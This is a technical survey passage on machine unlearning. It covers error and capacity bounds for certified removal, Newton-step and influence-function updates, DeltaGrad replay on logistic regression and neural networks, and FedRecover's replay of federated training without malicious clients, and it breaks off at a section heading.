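Regehr and colleagues ask how low the test loss can be after removing r points, whatever the algorithm and its running time. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the lowest excess test loss is of the order

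1/n + (r/n)² e^(−2ε/(p+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample, and the second is the extra error from unlearning. The upper bound proves that an algorithm achieves this rate, and the lower bound proves that no certified algorithm can beat it. The two bounds differ by a factor of the condition number, but for estimating an average they agree up to a constant.

Retraining from scratch has an excess loss of order 1/n + (r/n)², so approximate unlearning can gain at most the exponential factor in accuracy. With ε = 1, this factor is 0.93 for 25 parameters and practically 1 for 250,000. So at levels of ε that offer real protection, the reason to prefer approximate unlearning to retraining is its speed.

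The proof of the lower bound extends the coin argument to many dimensions. Each dataset is mostly zeros, plus a few points that all lie in one direction. After an adversary deletes those points, every dataset becomes the same set of zeros, so the certificate requires the outputs for all these datasets to resemble one common distribution. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with p, so ε must be of the order of p for the output to reveal the true direction. Allowing a positive δ does not change the rate.

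The algorithm that achieves the rate chooses at random between a point near the old parameters and a point in a wider region around the retrained ones. With 25 parameters and ε = 50, it chooses the wider region less than once in a million runs. An ε this large therefore lets the owner almost always publish a slightly perturbed version of the old model, which was trained on the data to be removed. The algorithm also saves no computation over retraining, because it has to find the retrained minimum first.

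Regehr and colleagues also improve the analysis of the one-step Newton method. Near the minimum of a smooth loss, moving the parameters by a distance d raises the loss only in proportion to d², so they replace a term proportional to r/n in the original bound on test loss with one proportional to (r/n)².

The table compares the capacities for a million training points, ε = 1 and an allowed excess test loss of 0.01. It sets all constants and logarithms to 1 and uses only the most restrictive term of each bound.

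| Method | Capacity, 25 parameters | Capacity, 250,000 parameters | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy without an update | 20,000 | 200 | Achieved, and the limit for methods that ignore the forget set |
| One Newton step, original analysis | 10,000 | 4,500 | Achieved by this algorithm |
| One Newton step, analysis of Regehr and colleagues | 100,000 | 14,000 | Achieved by this algorithm |
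| Gradient descent on the retain set | 100,000 | 100,000 | Achieved by this algorithm |
| Any certified algorithm | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | Upper limit |

The constants in a bound can matter more than its exponents. For the lender's logistic regression, with µ = 0.1, L = 0.35 and G = 1, the corrected bound of Allouah and colleagues includes the term 210(1/n + (r/n)²). With a million customers, this term stays below 0.01 for up to about 6,800 removals, or 0.7% of the data. With 10,000 customers, 210/n alone is 0.021, which is already above 0.01, so the theorem gives no guarantee even for a single removal.

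### As many parameters as data points

The formulas above treat µ, G and the other constants as fixed while n and p grow. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues explain in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) why this is unrealistic when p is comparable to n. Consider a logistic regression with feature vectors of length about 1. The summed curvature of all n points spreads over about n directions, so it is of order 1 in each direction. A penalty that doesn't outweigh the data must also have a summed curvature of order 1, so µ, the share of a single point, is about 1/n. With µ = 1/n, the distance bound of Sekhari and colleagues grows in proportion to n and is useless.

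Pandey and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, avoid this by assuming randomly distributed features and a strongly convex penalty on the summed loss. Their certificates hold for most datasets instead of all. Zou and colleagues find that removing even one point takes two Newton steps, but Pandey and colleagues prove that one step is enough as long as r grows more slowly than n^(1/4), up to logarithms. With more steps, the analysis of Zou and colleagues covers any r that grows more slowly than n^(1/3). For a million points, and ignoring constants, these thresholds are about 32 and 100 points. Larger removals may still be possible, but these proofs don't cover them.

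The disagreement comes from the type of noise. Zou and colleagues require a certificate with δ = 0 and use a form of Laplace noise. To hide a distance Δ, the length of this noise must be about pΔ/ε, whereas Gaussian noise only has to be about √p·Δ/ε long. Suppose n and p are both 10,000 and ε = 1. After one Newton step for a single removal, Δ is roughly 1/√n, or 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The Laplace noise then has a length of 100 and the Gaussian noise a length of 1.

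The noise changes the model's score for a new customer by about the length of the noise vector divided by √p. This change is about 1 for Laplace noise and 0.01 for Gaussian noise. A change of 1 can move a predicted probability from 50% to 73%, while a change of 0.01 makes almost no difference.

Pandey and colleagues attribute the extra step to the older certificate. Their own certificate requires that distinguishing the unlearned model from the retrained one be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on ε, both with a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 0.75, the best possible guess is right about 65% of the time. But this certificate allows rare outputs to reveal far more than typical ones, which a certificate with δ = 0 forbids. The number of steps needed therefore depends partly on how strict a guarantee the owner wants to give.

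Pandey and colleagues removed 1, 5 or 10 points at ε = 0.75 from simulated logistic regressions with 500 to 5,000 points and an equal number of parameters, p. After one Newton step with Gaussian noise, the difference in test loss from the retrained model fell roughly as 1/√p, but with Laplace noise it did not fall. With Gaussian noise, the difference grew roughly as r^1.4 when they removed r points, for r up to 50, which is slower than the r² in their bound. For removals of more than one point, they tried 1,000 random subsets, so the worst forget set could produce a larger difference.

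### Taking more steps for a larger removal

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, analyse repeated Newton steps for linear models when the old and new minima may be far apart. They begin with a bound on that distance. Its derivation mirrors the earlier one, but measures the forget set's gradients at the retrained minimum w′ instead of the old minimum ŵ:

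‖ŵ − w′‖ ≤ (r/n) · π(w′)/µ,

where π(w) is the length of the forget set's average gradient at w, including the penalty. Doikov and Koloskova interpret π as the prediction error on the removed data. The bound is exact for the 10,000 coin flips at the start, half of them ones. Removing 2,000 ones moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.375, where each removed point has a gradient of −1.25. With µ = 2, the formula gives 0.2 × 1.25/2 = 0.125.

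If the retrained model would predict the departed customers well, even a large removal moves the minimum only slightly. "Prediction error" is a loose description because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, removing 1,000 ones and 1,000 zeros leaves the estimate at 0.5 and π at zero, even though the prediction was off by 0.5 for every removed flip.

A plain Newton step can overshoot badly when it starts far from the minimum, especially where the loss is nearly flat. Doikov and Koloskova therefore add damping proportional to the length of the current gradient. Strong damping keeps the steps short far from the minimum, then fades as the gradient shrinks, and the method turns into an ordinary Newton method. The proof requires the third derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score to be at most Q times the second, instead of requiring a Lipschitz Hessian. Q is 0 for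 squared loss and 1 for logistic loss.

For a strongly convex penalty, their proof limits the number of steps to

2Q · rπ(ŵ)/(µ(n − r)) + 2 ln(g₀/g_K),

where g₀ and g_K are the lengths of the first and last gradients. The theorem states the first term as a square root, but the proof supports only the first power, which is larger when the minima are far apart.

The next table applies this bound to the lender's 10,000 customers, with π at its maximum of 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1. It also includes the standard bound for gradient descent from the same starting point. Both methods stop within a millionth of the retrained parameters.

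| Points removed | µ | Limit on gradient steps | Limit on damped Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 26 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2,025 | 53 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 2,427 | 539 |

For 2,000 deletions at µ = 0.1, a single Newton step had a worse guarantee than no update. With repeated steps, the lender can bring the parameters as close to those of a retrained model as it wants, and the noise then depends on the remaining distance instead of the size of the removal. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a distance of a millionth requires noise of about 0.00001 per parameter, far too little to affect predictions. A larger removal therefore needs more steps, but the certificate still holds.

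In these bounds, the Newton method has a clear advantage only when the penalty is weak, and each of its steps needs a Hessian as well as a gradient. The first term of its bound grows in proportion to the distance between the minima, whereas the gradient-descent bound grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Doikov and Koloskova report no experiments, so it is unclear how many steps the method needs in practice.

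Deleting many points can also remove most of the saving over retraining. At µ = 0.1, the lender's minimum lies at most 10 from the origin, so gradient descent from scratch needs at most 28 steps. Starting from the old parameters, it needs at most 20 steps after 100 deletions, but up to 26 after the worst-case choice of 2,000. If the 2,000 customers leave at random, the old parameters are typically about 0.05 from the new minimum, and 19 steps are enough.

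More steps also cannot help when the retrained model itself predicts poorly after an unbalanced removal. The guarantee still requires a convex loss and a penalty, because the distance bound and the step count both grow without limit as µ approaches zero.

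## Removing large shares of data from logistic regression: three retraining studies

The bounds so far describe the worst forget set and are often many times larger than the errors in practice. Researchers have to retrain the model to measure the actual errors. Three teams did this for logistic regression, after removing between a fraction of a percent and nearly half of the data. The penalised loss has only one minimum, so any gap between the updated and the retrained model comes from the update or from training that stopped early.

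### Replaying the training run after a random removal

DeltaGrad replays training, but on most steps it computes only the forget set's gradients and estimates the rest from saved gradients, corrected for curvature. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) mostly tests removals of up to 1%, but an appendix reports removing up to 20% of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, randomly chosen. The penalty was µ = 0.005, and DeltaGrad computed exact gradients on the first ten steps and on every fifth step after that.

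When 20% of the images were removed, the retrained parameters were on the order of 0.1 away from the original ones. DeltaGrad's parameters were about 0.001 away from the retrained ones, so the replay reproduced roughly 99% of the change. For removals of up to 1%, this gap between DeltaGrad and retraining was below 0.0001. Test accuracy after the 20% removal was 87.460% for DeltaGrad and 87.458% for retraining.

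DeltaGrad was modestly faster than retraining, taking 1.53 seconds instead of 2.27. This is a speed-up of about 1.5, although the appendix text gives 1.67. For removals of up to 1%, the speed-up on MNIST was as high as 2.6.

A count of gradients explains most of this decline. Retraining computes n − r gradients per pass through the data. DeltaGrad does the same on one step in five, and on the other four it computes r gradients. If we ignore all other work, the speed-up is

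5 / (1 + 4r/(n − r)).

This gives a speed-up of 4.8 for a removal of 1%, 2.5 for 20% and exactly 1 for 50%. Computing exact gradients less often can raise the speed-up, but never above (n − r)/r. The replay saves nothing once half of the data is removed, because the forget set is then as large as the retain set.

The proof of DeltaGrad's accuracy does not cover a removal of this size. It assumes a strongly convex loss and a small removal fraction, and the explicit error bound that Wu and colleagues derive holds only while

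µ/2 > µr/(n − r) + MGr/(µn).

With µ = 0.005 and the lender's values of G = 1 and M = 0.1, this condition fails once r/n exceeds about 0.012%, or seven of the 60,000 images. The good result at 20% is therefore an observation about one dataset and one way of choosing the forget set.

### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Influence estimates can also predict a single quantity, such as the model's score for one test point, without building the updated model. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such predictions on groups chosen to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. They set the penalty by cross-validation, which gave values of µ between 0.0001 and 0.022.

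For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups of training points (slightly fewer for MNIST), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. In some groups, the points shared a feature value or a class, or clustered together by their features or gradients. In others, the points all had a strongly positive influence on the loss at one test point, or all had a strongly negative one. A few groups were random. They retrained the model once without each group and compared the actual and predicted changes in the score of a test point, the loss at a test point, and the total loss on the removed group.

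The predictions ranked the groups almost correctly. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99. But the sizes of the predicted changes were often far off, and usually too small.

The one exception was groups whose removal should lower the loss at a test point. The influence estimate extends that loss along a straight line, but the true loss curves upward, above that line. Increases in loss therefore tend to be larger than predicted, and decreases smaller.

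A good ranking is enough to identify which data source matters most, but for unlearning, the estimated size of each effect must also be accurate. If an estimate recovers 75% of every group's true effect, its rank correlation with retraining is 1, but an update based on it leaves a quarter of each group's effect in the model. The underestimate of the loss on the removed group matters most for unlearning, since the retrained model does worse on the forget set than the influence estimate predicts. Koh and colleagues also tried updating the parameters with the influence estimate and then computing this loss exactly, but that did not help much.

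### The Newton step and its error bound

The Newton step, which uses only the curvature of the retained points, was much more accurate. Its predictions were close to the retrained values on most datasets, with larger errors on the hospital data. Koh and colleagues left MNIST out of this comparison because computing a new Hessian for every group would have taken too long.

They also prove a bound on the error of the Newton step. In the notation used here, with µ supplied by the penalty, the error in a measured quantity is at most

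C · MG²r² / (µ³n²),

where C limits how fast that quantity changes as the parameters move. The original statement adds the smallest curvature of the full data to the penalty, which makes the bound smaller. That step isn't safe, because some of this curvature can disappear with the forget set, and only the penalty is certain to remain.

The bound has the same dependence on r, n and µ as the distance bound of Sekhari and colleagues and is just as pessimistic. For the hospital data, µ is 0.00022. With C = 1 and the lender's G and M, the bound allows an error of almost 600 million in a score when a quarter of the points are removed. A change of 5 is enough to turn an undecided prediction into a confident one. The data, rather than the penalty, must have supplied enough curvature in the relevant directions to keep the observed errors small, but not every dataset does, so a general bound cannot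 include that curvature.

### Why a good ranking is not guaranteed

A group of identical points illustrates when the ranking can fail. Koh and colleagues show that the Newton prediction for a test score is then the influence prediction divided by 1 − q, where q is the group's share of the total curvature in the direction of those points.

Suppose the lender has two groups of 100 identical customers. The first group supplies 1% of the curvature in its direction, because thousands of similar customers remain. The second supplies 90% of the curvature in a different direction, because hardly anyone else has that kind of loan. If the influence estimate predicts that removing the first group changes a test score by 0.5 and removing the second changes it by 0.1, the Newton step predicts changes of 0.505 and 1.0. The second group's effect is therefore about twice the first's, although the influence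 estimate put it at one fifth.

Koh and colleagues built a small two-dimensional dataset with this property. They moved repeated points nearer to the origin or further away to set q separately along each axis, and the rankings no longer agreed. In general, the correction for identical points can be as large as the condition number, so corrections can differ greatly between groups when the penalty is light.

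With groups of different points, even the direction of the predicted change can be wrong. A second counterexample was constructed from 120 points drawn in 60 dimensions. It used the pairs for which the influence estimate and the Newton step pointed in the most different directions, and a test point computed to make the disagreement as clear as possible. For some pairs, the two predictions had opposite signs. Nothing similar appeared in the real datasets.

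The reason real data behave so much better is unknown. Part of the explanation may be that group sizes differed by a factor of 100. Larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, which by itself makes the two rankings more similar. A heavier penalty also generally raised the correlation, as the theory suggests.

The pattern also held for groups that the researchers had not constructed. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, and removing everything one of them wrote closely resembles a real deletion request. For these removals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the kind of text. The most productive crowdworker wrote 35,000 of the 392,702 examples, or about 9%.

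### A correction for points that act together

The usual influence prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the way in which members reinforce or offset one another. If d is the change in parameters from the influence estimate and f is the quantity of interest, such as the average test loss, they predict a change of

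∇f · d + ½ dᵀH_f d,

where H_f is the Hessian of f at the old parameters. The first term is the usual prediction. Since d is a sum over the removed points, the second term is a sum over pairs of them. In logistic regression, a pair with similar features typically adds to the predicted loss if the two labels agree and subtracts from it if they differ. Removing two near-duplicates therefore does more damage than the two separate predictions suggest, because neither point remains to stand in for the other.

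The earlier least-squares example shows the effect of the extra term. Removing the fourth point moves the minimum from 3 to 2, but the influence estimate is 2.25. Suppose the test loss is ½(2w − 4)². Retraining then reduces it from 2 to 0. The usual prediction multiplies the slope at the old minimum, 4, by the estimated step, −0.75, and gives −3. The extra term adds ½ × 4 × 0.75² = 1.125, so the new prediction is −1.875, much closer to the true change of −2.

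But −1.875 is the change in test loss between w = 3 and w = 2.25. The correction improves the loss prediction but leaves the estimated parameters at 2.25, so it does not improve the unlearning update.

Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, including logistic regression on MNIST with an exact Hessian. For each, they formed 50 groups of similar points, retrained without each group, and compared the rankings. The new prediction had the highest rank correlation in all six, exceeding that of the usual prediction by as much as 0.67. The usual prediction was already strong on MNIST, so the large gains came from harder cases. An older correction by Basu and colleagues, which refines the parameter change instead of the loss, was unstable.

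All groups within a combination had the same size, so differences in size could not inflate the correlation. However, each group had only 400 points, or 100 for the smallest dataset, and 400 points is less than 1% of the MNIST training data. It remains unknown how well the correction works when a quarter of the data is removed and the error in d itself is much larger.

### Random and targeted removal

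Before comparing any unlearning methods, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis asked how much the retrained model changes. They used six datasets. To choose each point to delete, they first picked a class, either at random for every deletion or the same class each time. They then picked a point within that class, either at random or the one with the longest feature vector, which is a rough way to find outliers.

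Removing close to half of the data evenly across the classes barely changed the retrained model's test accuracy. Accuracy fell only after more than 90% of the data was gone. Real datasets contain many similar points, and a few from each class are enough to find a good boundary between the classes. Deleting data from a single class had a much larger effect, and removing that class's outliers first made accuracy fall fastest.

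The next table gives the share of the training data they had to remove from one class, outliers first, to lower the retrained model's test accuracy by 1%, 5% and 10%. They compared the unlearning methods on these three removals.

| Dataset | Features | Removed for a 1% drop | Removed for a 5% drop | Removed for a 10% drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 784 | 20% | 30% | 37.5% |
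| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 1% | 5% | 7.5% |
| COVTYPE, forest types | 54 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| HIGGS, particle collisions | 28 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and ships | 3,072 | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| EPSILON, a benchmark set | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 25% |

The removal fraction alone is a poor measure of how hard a deletion is. Removing 37.5% of the data from the two-digit MNIST task causes the same drop in accuracy as removing 7.5% from the ten-digit task. Both amounts equal about three-quarters of one class.

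The DeltaGrad test removed 20% of the same ten-digit dataset at random. Its matching test accuracies are almost no evidence of unlearning, because the original model would probably have matched too without any update. The distances are better evidence, since DeltaGrad reproduced nearly all of the change in the parameters. But that change was small for a removal of this size. The gap between the worst choice of deletions and a typical random one is a factor of about 120 for 12,000 images, compared with fifty for the lender's 2,000 deletions.

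A longer move is also harder to follow because the curvature changes more along the way, and an error of 1% on a short move can grow to a large fraction of a long one. The model in the DeltaGrad test may also have been easy to replay because it had a heavier penalty, which damps errors during the replay, and a shorter training run, which gives them less time to build up. It reached about 87.5% accuracy, whereas the logistic regression of Koh and colleagues reached 92.1% on MNIST with a penalty one-fifth as large.

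Redundancy in real data can also make unlearning faster. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) estimate each training point's influence and skip the low-influence points when unlearning. On image and text tasks, this cut running time by up to about half, while accuracy and resistance to membership inference stayed similar.

Their theoretical argument covers only small forget sets, and skipping low-influence points is riskier when the request is large. Koh and colleagues note that each point in a cluster may have little influence because its neighbours could replace it, yet removing the whole cluster can change the model considerably. If all customers with one unusual type of loan leave together, a filter that scores them one at a time could skip them all.

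### Comparing three updates on targeted removals

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared DeltaGrad with two methods they call Influence and Fisher. Influence is the certified-removal update described earlier. Fisher also takes a Newton step on the retain set, but then adds noise to the parameters, with more noise in flat directions. The penalty was only 0.0001 in all experiments.

Influence computes its update from the gradients of the forget set, and Fisher from those of the retain set. Without noise, the two updates are the same if the model starts at an exact minimum. They differ when training stops early or when the owner removes the data in several batches. Fisher's gradient then includes the error left from earlier steps, so its next step corrects that error, while the Influence step does not. But Fisher has to compute a gradient over the whole retain set for each update.

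To judge the result, the researchers computed the accuracy of the updated and the retrained model on the deleted points and divided the difference by the sum. If the retrained model gets 60% of the deleted points right and the updated model 90%, this disparity is 30/150, or 20%. They call a low disparity "certifiability", but it is a measurement without an (ε, δ) guarantee. The disparity is better at detecting incomplete unlearning after targeted removal than after random removal. When most of one class is removed, the retrained model does badly on the deleted points, so an updated model that still fits them has noticeably higher accuracy. After a random removal, both models would do well on the deleted points even if the update had done nothing.

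The disparity grew with the size of the removal for all three methods. It grew most for the fastest settings, in which Influence and Fisher removed everything in one step and DeltaGrad computed an exact gradient only once in 100 steps.

Which method was fastest depended mainly on the number of features. On the forest and particle datasets, with 54 and 28 features, the Hessian is tiny, and single Newton steps were up to about 200 and 50 times faster than retraining. DeltaGrad was slower than retraining on both. On the image and EPSILON datasets, with 3,072 and 2,000 features, single Newton steps were only 5 and 1.8 times faster than retraining. DeltaGrad, with an exact gradient every 50 steps, was 2.9 and 2.5 times faster at a similar disparity. These gains are close to what is possible, because at the largest removals, of 20% and 25%, computing the forget-set gradients would by itself limit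 the speed-up to 3.8 and 2.9.

Wu and colleagues had reported speed-ups of 2 and 1.6 times on the same forest and particle data. But they removed at most 1% of the data, and they used a graphics processor and batches of 10,200 points. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used ordinary processors and batches of 512. An exact gradient for 512 points with a few dozen features takes very little time to compute, so the fixed work in each approximate step, such as reading saved values, probably takes more time than the approximation saves.

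Small batches also make DeltaGrad less accurate. The researchers wanted to shorten training by using a learning rate above 1, but this amplified DeltaGrad's errors, so they kept it at 1 for every method. The comparison therefore uses a shared training set-up rather than the one that suits DeltaGrad best.

### Removing the data in batches

Splitting the forget set into smaller batches and recomputing the Hessian for each one generally lowered the disparity of the Newton updates, as expected from the residual bound.

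This approach is limited by the time it takes to compute each Hessian. With eight batches, the speed-up over retraining on the cat and ship images fell from 5 to 1.03, so unlearning took about as long as retraining. On EPSILON it fell from 1.8 to 0.35, so unlearning took almost three times as long. Batches therefore make sense for models with few features, where even several Hessians take little time to compute.

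More noise also lowered the disparity, but it reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on where each method added the noise. At the highest noise level on MNIST, the error in test accuracy, measured on the same scale as the disparity, reached about 19% for Influence, 40% for Fisher and 79% for DeltaGrad. Influence adds noise to the loss before training, so the optimiser can limit the loss of accuracy. DeltaGrad adds equal noise to every parameter at the end, regardless of the curvature.

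### A rule for when to retrain

An owner who uses approximate updates has to know when the accumulated error is too large. Measuring the disparity directly would require the retrained model, which the owner is trying to avoid computing. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose to predict it from test accuracy:

predicted disparity = c × change in test accuracy since the original training.

They measure the change in accuracy on the same scale as the disparity. To find c, the owner simulates one large deletion before any real request arrives, both updates and retrains the model, and divides the disparity by the change in accuracy. Suppose c is 3 and the lender's test accuracy later falls from 90% to 86%. The change is 4/176, or 2.3%, and the predicted disparity is three times that, or 6.8%. If the limit were 5%, the lender would retrain because the predicted disparity exceeds it.

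The researchers tested the rule with Fisher and random deletions from one class, up to 45% of the data (9.5% for the ten-digit task). The linear correlation between disparity and change in accuracy was at least 0.88 on five datasets and 0.48 on the particle data. The prediction errors varied much more. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error, was 0.4 percentage points for the two-digit task and 1.8 for the ten-digit task, but about 21 for the forest data and 49 for the particle data. The rule would be of little use for enforcing a limit of a few percent on the last two.

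The rule also depends on the type of deletion used to set c. After a large random removal, test accuracy hardly changes, so the predicted disparity stays near zero and the rule never triggers retraining, however far the parameters are from the retrained ones. After a large removal from one class, even a perfect update loses accuracy, because the retrained model does too, so the owner would retrain unnecessarily. The running total of residual bounds in certified removal avoids both mistakes because it measures the error of the update itself. However, with a penalty as light as 0.0001, the worst-case version of that bound would use up the budget almost at once.

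## Saved updates on neural networks: DeltaGrad's modified version and FedRecover

On an approximate step, DeltaGrad corrects the gradient saved at the same step of the original run for the distance between the two runs:

new gradient ≈ saved gradient + B × (new parameters − saved parameters).

DeltaGrad estimates the gradient using a matrix B in place of the Hessian, then subtracts the forget set's share. L-BFGS, a numerical optimisation method, builds B from a few recorded pairs of parameter and gradient changes. Wu and colleagues' accuracy proof requires strong convexity, but a neural network's loss can curve downward, and L-BFGS can then approximate the Hessian very badly.

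### The secant condition

Every few steps, DeltaGrad computes the full gradient exactly. It then records Δw, the difference between the new and the saved parameters, and Δg, the difference between the two gradients. L-BFGS requires its estimate to reproduce the latest pair:

BΔw = Δg.

This is the secant condition. L-BFGS is also meant to produce a positive definite B, which means that v·Bv is positive for every non-zero vector v and the estimated loss curves upward in every direction. For v = Δw, the secant condition then implies Δw·Δg > 0. If this inner product is zero or negative, no positive definite matrix can satisfy the condition. Strong convexity prevents this because it makes Δw·Δg at least µ‖Δw‖².

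For example, the loss 0.2w₁² − 0.1w₂² has curvature 0.4 along the first axis and −0.2 along the second, so its surface is a saddle. The table shows three possible pairs and the estimate that the usual L-BFGS formula gives from each pair alone.

| Parameter change | Gradient change | Inner product | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.4, −0.4) | −0.4 | Curvature of −0.46 along the first axis instead of 0.4 |
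| (1, 1.4) | (0.4, −0.28) | 0.008 | Curvature of 20 along the first axis instead of 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.2) | 1.4 | Curvature of 0.25 along the second axis instead of −0.2 |

The first pair violates the requirement, and the estimate has the wrong sign in a direction where the loss is well behaved. The second pair barely satisfies it, but the formula divides by the inner product, which is close to zero, so the estimate is far too large. The third pair easily satisfies the requirement, but its inner product reflects only the average curvature along the line between the two runs, so the positive definite estimate misses the downward curve along the second axis.

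An ordinary L-BFGS optimiser can avoid pairs like the first by choosing a suitable step length, but DeltaGrad cannot do this because it compares two runs whose positions are already fixed.

### Two tests for a network

For neural networks, Wu and colleagues use a modified version of DeltaGrad, Algorithm 4, which adds tests for local convexity and local smoothness.

The algorithm runs its convexity test on the exact steps. If Δw·Δg is zero or negative, it discards the pair. It still uses the exact gradient for that step, but the approximate steps that follow rely on older pairs. In Algorithm 4, a failed convexity test does not make the next step exact, although the paper's main text describes the method as computing exact gradients wherever the loss is not convex.

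Wu and colleagues found that even a small difference in parameters between the two runs could make the estimated gradient very inaccurate. At each approximate step, the algorithm therefore tests smoothness by comparing the size of the current parameter difference, v, with that of the estimated change in the gradient, Bv. When ‖Bv‖ is at least as large as ‖v‖, it rejects the estimate, computes the exact gradient and restarts the schedule of exact steps from there.

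In the saddle example, this test would catch the second pair if the runs differed along the first axis, because the estimated gradient change would exceed 20 for a difference of 1. The third pair can pass both tests. If the runs later differ by 1 along the second axis, the estimated gradient change is (−0.23, 0.25), which is short enough to pass, but the true change is (0, −0.2).

Wu and colleagues set the cut-off by hand, and it amounts to a curvature of 1. Gradient descent with their step size of 0.1 is stable at curvatures up to 20, so the test may also reject correct estimates, which would slow the method down but not make it less accurate.

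An error that passes both tests can grow during the rest of the run. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.2, each gradient step multiplies the gap between the replay and true retraining by 1.02, so the gap is about seven times as large after 100 steps. With a curvature of +0.2, it would shrink to about 13% of its original size. Early errors therefore shrink under a strongly convex loss, but they may grow in a neural network.

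### One small network and one frozen one

The one network that Wu and colleagues trained in full for their tests classifies MNIST digits and has two layers, with 300 hidden units and roughly 240,000 parameters. They trained it with plain full-batch gradient descent and removed up to 1% of the images at random. After a 1% removal, test accuracy was 92.370% for DeltaGrad and 92.373% for retraining. This match is weak evidence of unlearning because the removal was small and random. DeltaGrad's parameters also ended fairly close to the retrained ones.

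DeltaGrad was about 1.4 times faster than retraining, and its settings would not have allowed much more. The first quarter of the steps were exact, a phase that the authors call burn-in, and so was every second step after that. Exact steps therefore made up at least

1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 62.5%

of the run. Even if the other steps took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.625 = 1.6. Failed smoothness tests add exact steps, and Mercuri and colleagues point out that the checks themselves add computation.

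The forget set's gradients lower the ceiling further as the removal grows. By the same count as for logistic regression, the highest possible speed-up with these settings is

1 / (0.625 + 0.375 × r/(n − r)).

This is 1.59 for a removal of 1% and 1.39 for 20%. Wu and colleagues did not try removals above 1% on the network.

For more complicated models, they advise computing exact gradients for up to the first half of the run, and then at every second step or every step. If the first half is exact, using exact gradients at every second step afterwards limits the speed-up to 1.33, while using them at every step is the same as ordinary retraining.

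Wu and colleagues also tested DeltaGrad on ResNet152, an image network with 152 layers, but they trained only the last layer and kept the parameters that the other layers had learned earlier on other images. As they acknowledge, this is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features, so the loss is convex again. They removed up to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. DeltaGrad was up to three times faster than retraining, and its parameters were at most 0.004 away from the retrained ones, while the original parameters were up to 0.02 away. As with certified removal on fixed features, the deletion doesn't change the layers that produce the features.

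### Replaying federated training without some clients

Replay with L-BFGS estimates has also been used in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client computes an update on its own data, and the server combines the updates. A malicious client can send manipulated updates that ruin the model or plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger. The server may detect such clients only after many rounds, when they have already affected the model.

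Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, have the server restart from the initial model and replay the training without the malicious clients. The server has saved the model and every client's update from each round. For each remaining client i, it estimates

new update ≈ saved update + Bᵢ × (new model − saved model),

so the clients themselves have nothing to compute in most rounds. The correction is necessary because the honest clients computed their saved updates on a poisoned model. Each client has its own L-BFGS matrix, Bᵢ. When the researchers used one matrix for all clients, the recovered model could be little better than random guessing.

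DeltaGrad saves one average gradient per step and has to recompute the forget set's share of it, which takes more work as the forget set grows. The FedRecover server stores each client's update separately and can leave out the malicious ones, so a larger forget set means fewer updates to estimate. Storing every update can take a lot of space, however. Cao and colleagues estimate that the server would need about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with ResNet-20, a small image network. Their own experiments needed at most 200 gigabytes.

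### Four ways to limit the errors

FedRecover does not test for convexity, so a pair with a negative inner product, like the first in the saddle example, can enter the L-BFGS formula. The method relies instead on four safeguards, in each of which the server requests exact updates from clients.

During warm-up, all clients compute exact updates for the first 20 rounds, which provides the first pairs for L-BFGS. Periodic correction repeats this every tenth round to keep the pairs current. In abnormality fixing, the server requests an exact update from a single client whenever any entry of that client's estimated update exceeds a threshold. The server sets the threshold so that at most one in a million entries would have exceeded it in any round of the original training. Final tuning uses exact updates in the last five rounds, because stopping right after an estimated round can leave the model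 unstable.

For a training run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact rounds. Before any abnormality fixing, this saves each client about 89% of the work of retraining. The figure excludes the server's work.

### A theorem that assumes good estimates

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the recovered and the retrained model. They assume that every client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, that the server has found all malicious clients, and that it combines updates by a weighted average. Abnormality fixing is switched off, and the step size η is at most 1/L. They also assume that no estimated update is ever off by more than a constant E. With q = √(1 − ηµ), the distance after t rounds is at most

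qᵗ × (initial distance) + ηE(1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q).

If both runs start from the same model, the first term is zero and the second is at most 2E/µ. For E = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 when µ = 0.1 and 20 when µ = 0.001.

The last assumption contains the hardest part of the problem, which is how well L-BFGS works. The theorem takes this accuracy, measured by E, as given, whereas Wu and colleagues derive the accuracy of their estimates from strong convexity and a small removal. The bound also does not include the number of removed clients. If more malicious clients pushed the original run further from the honest one, the corrections would have to span a larger distance and E would probably rise, but the theorem does not quantify the increase.

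The bound also does not improve when the server corrects more often, because the proof allows for an error of E in every round, so it cannot explain why the safeguards work. Cao and colleagues note that the assumptions may not hold for neural networks, and they turn to experiments.

### Accuracy as more clients turn out to be malicious

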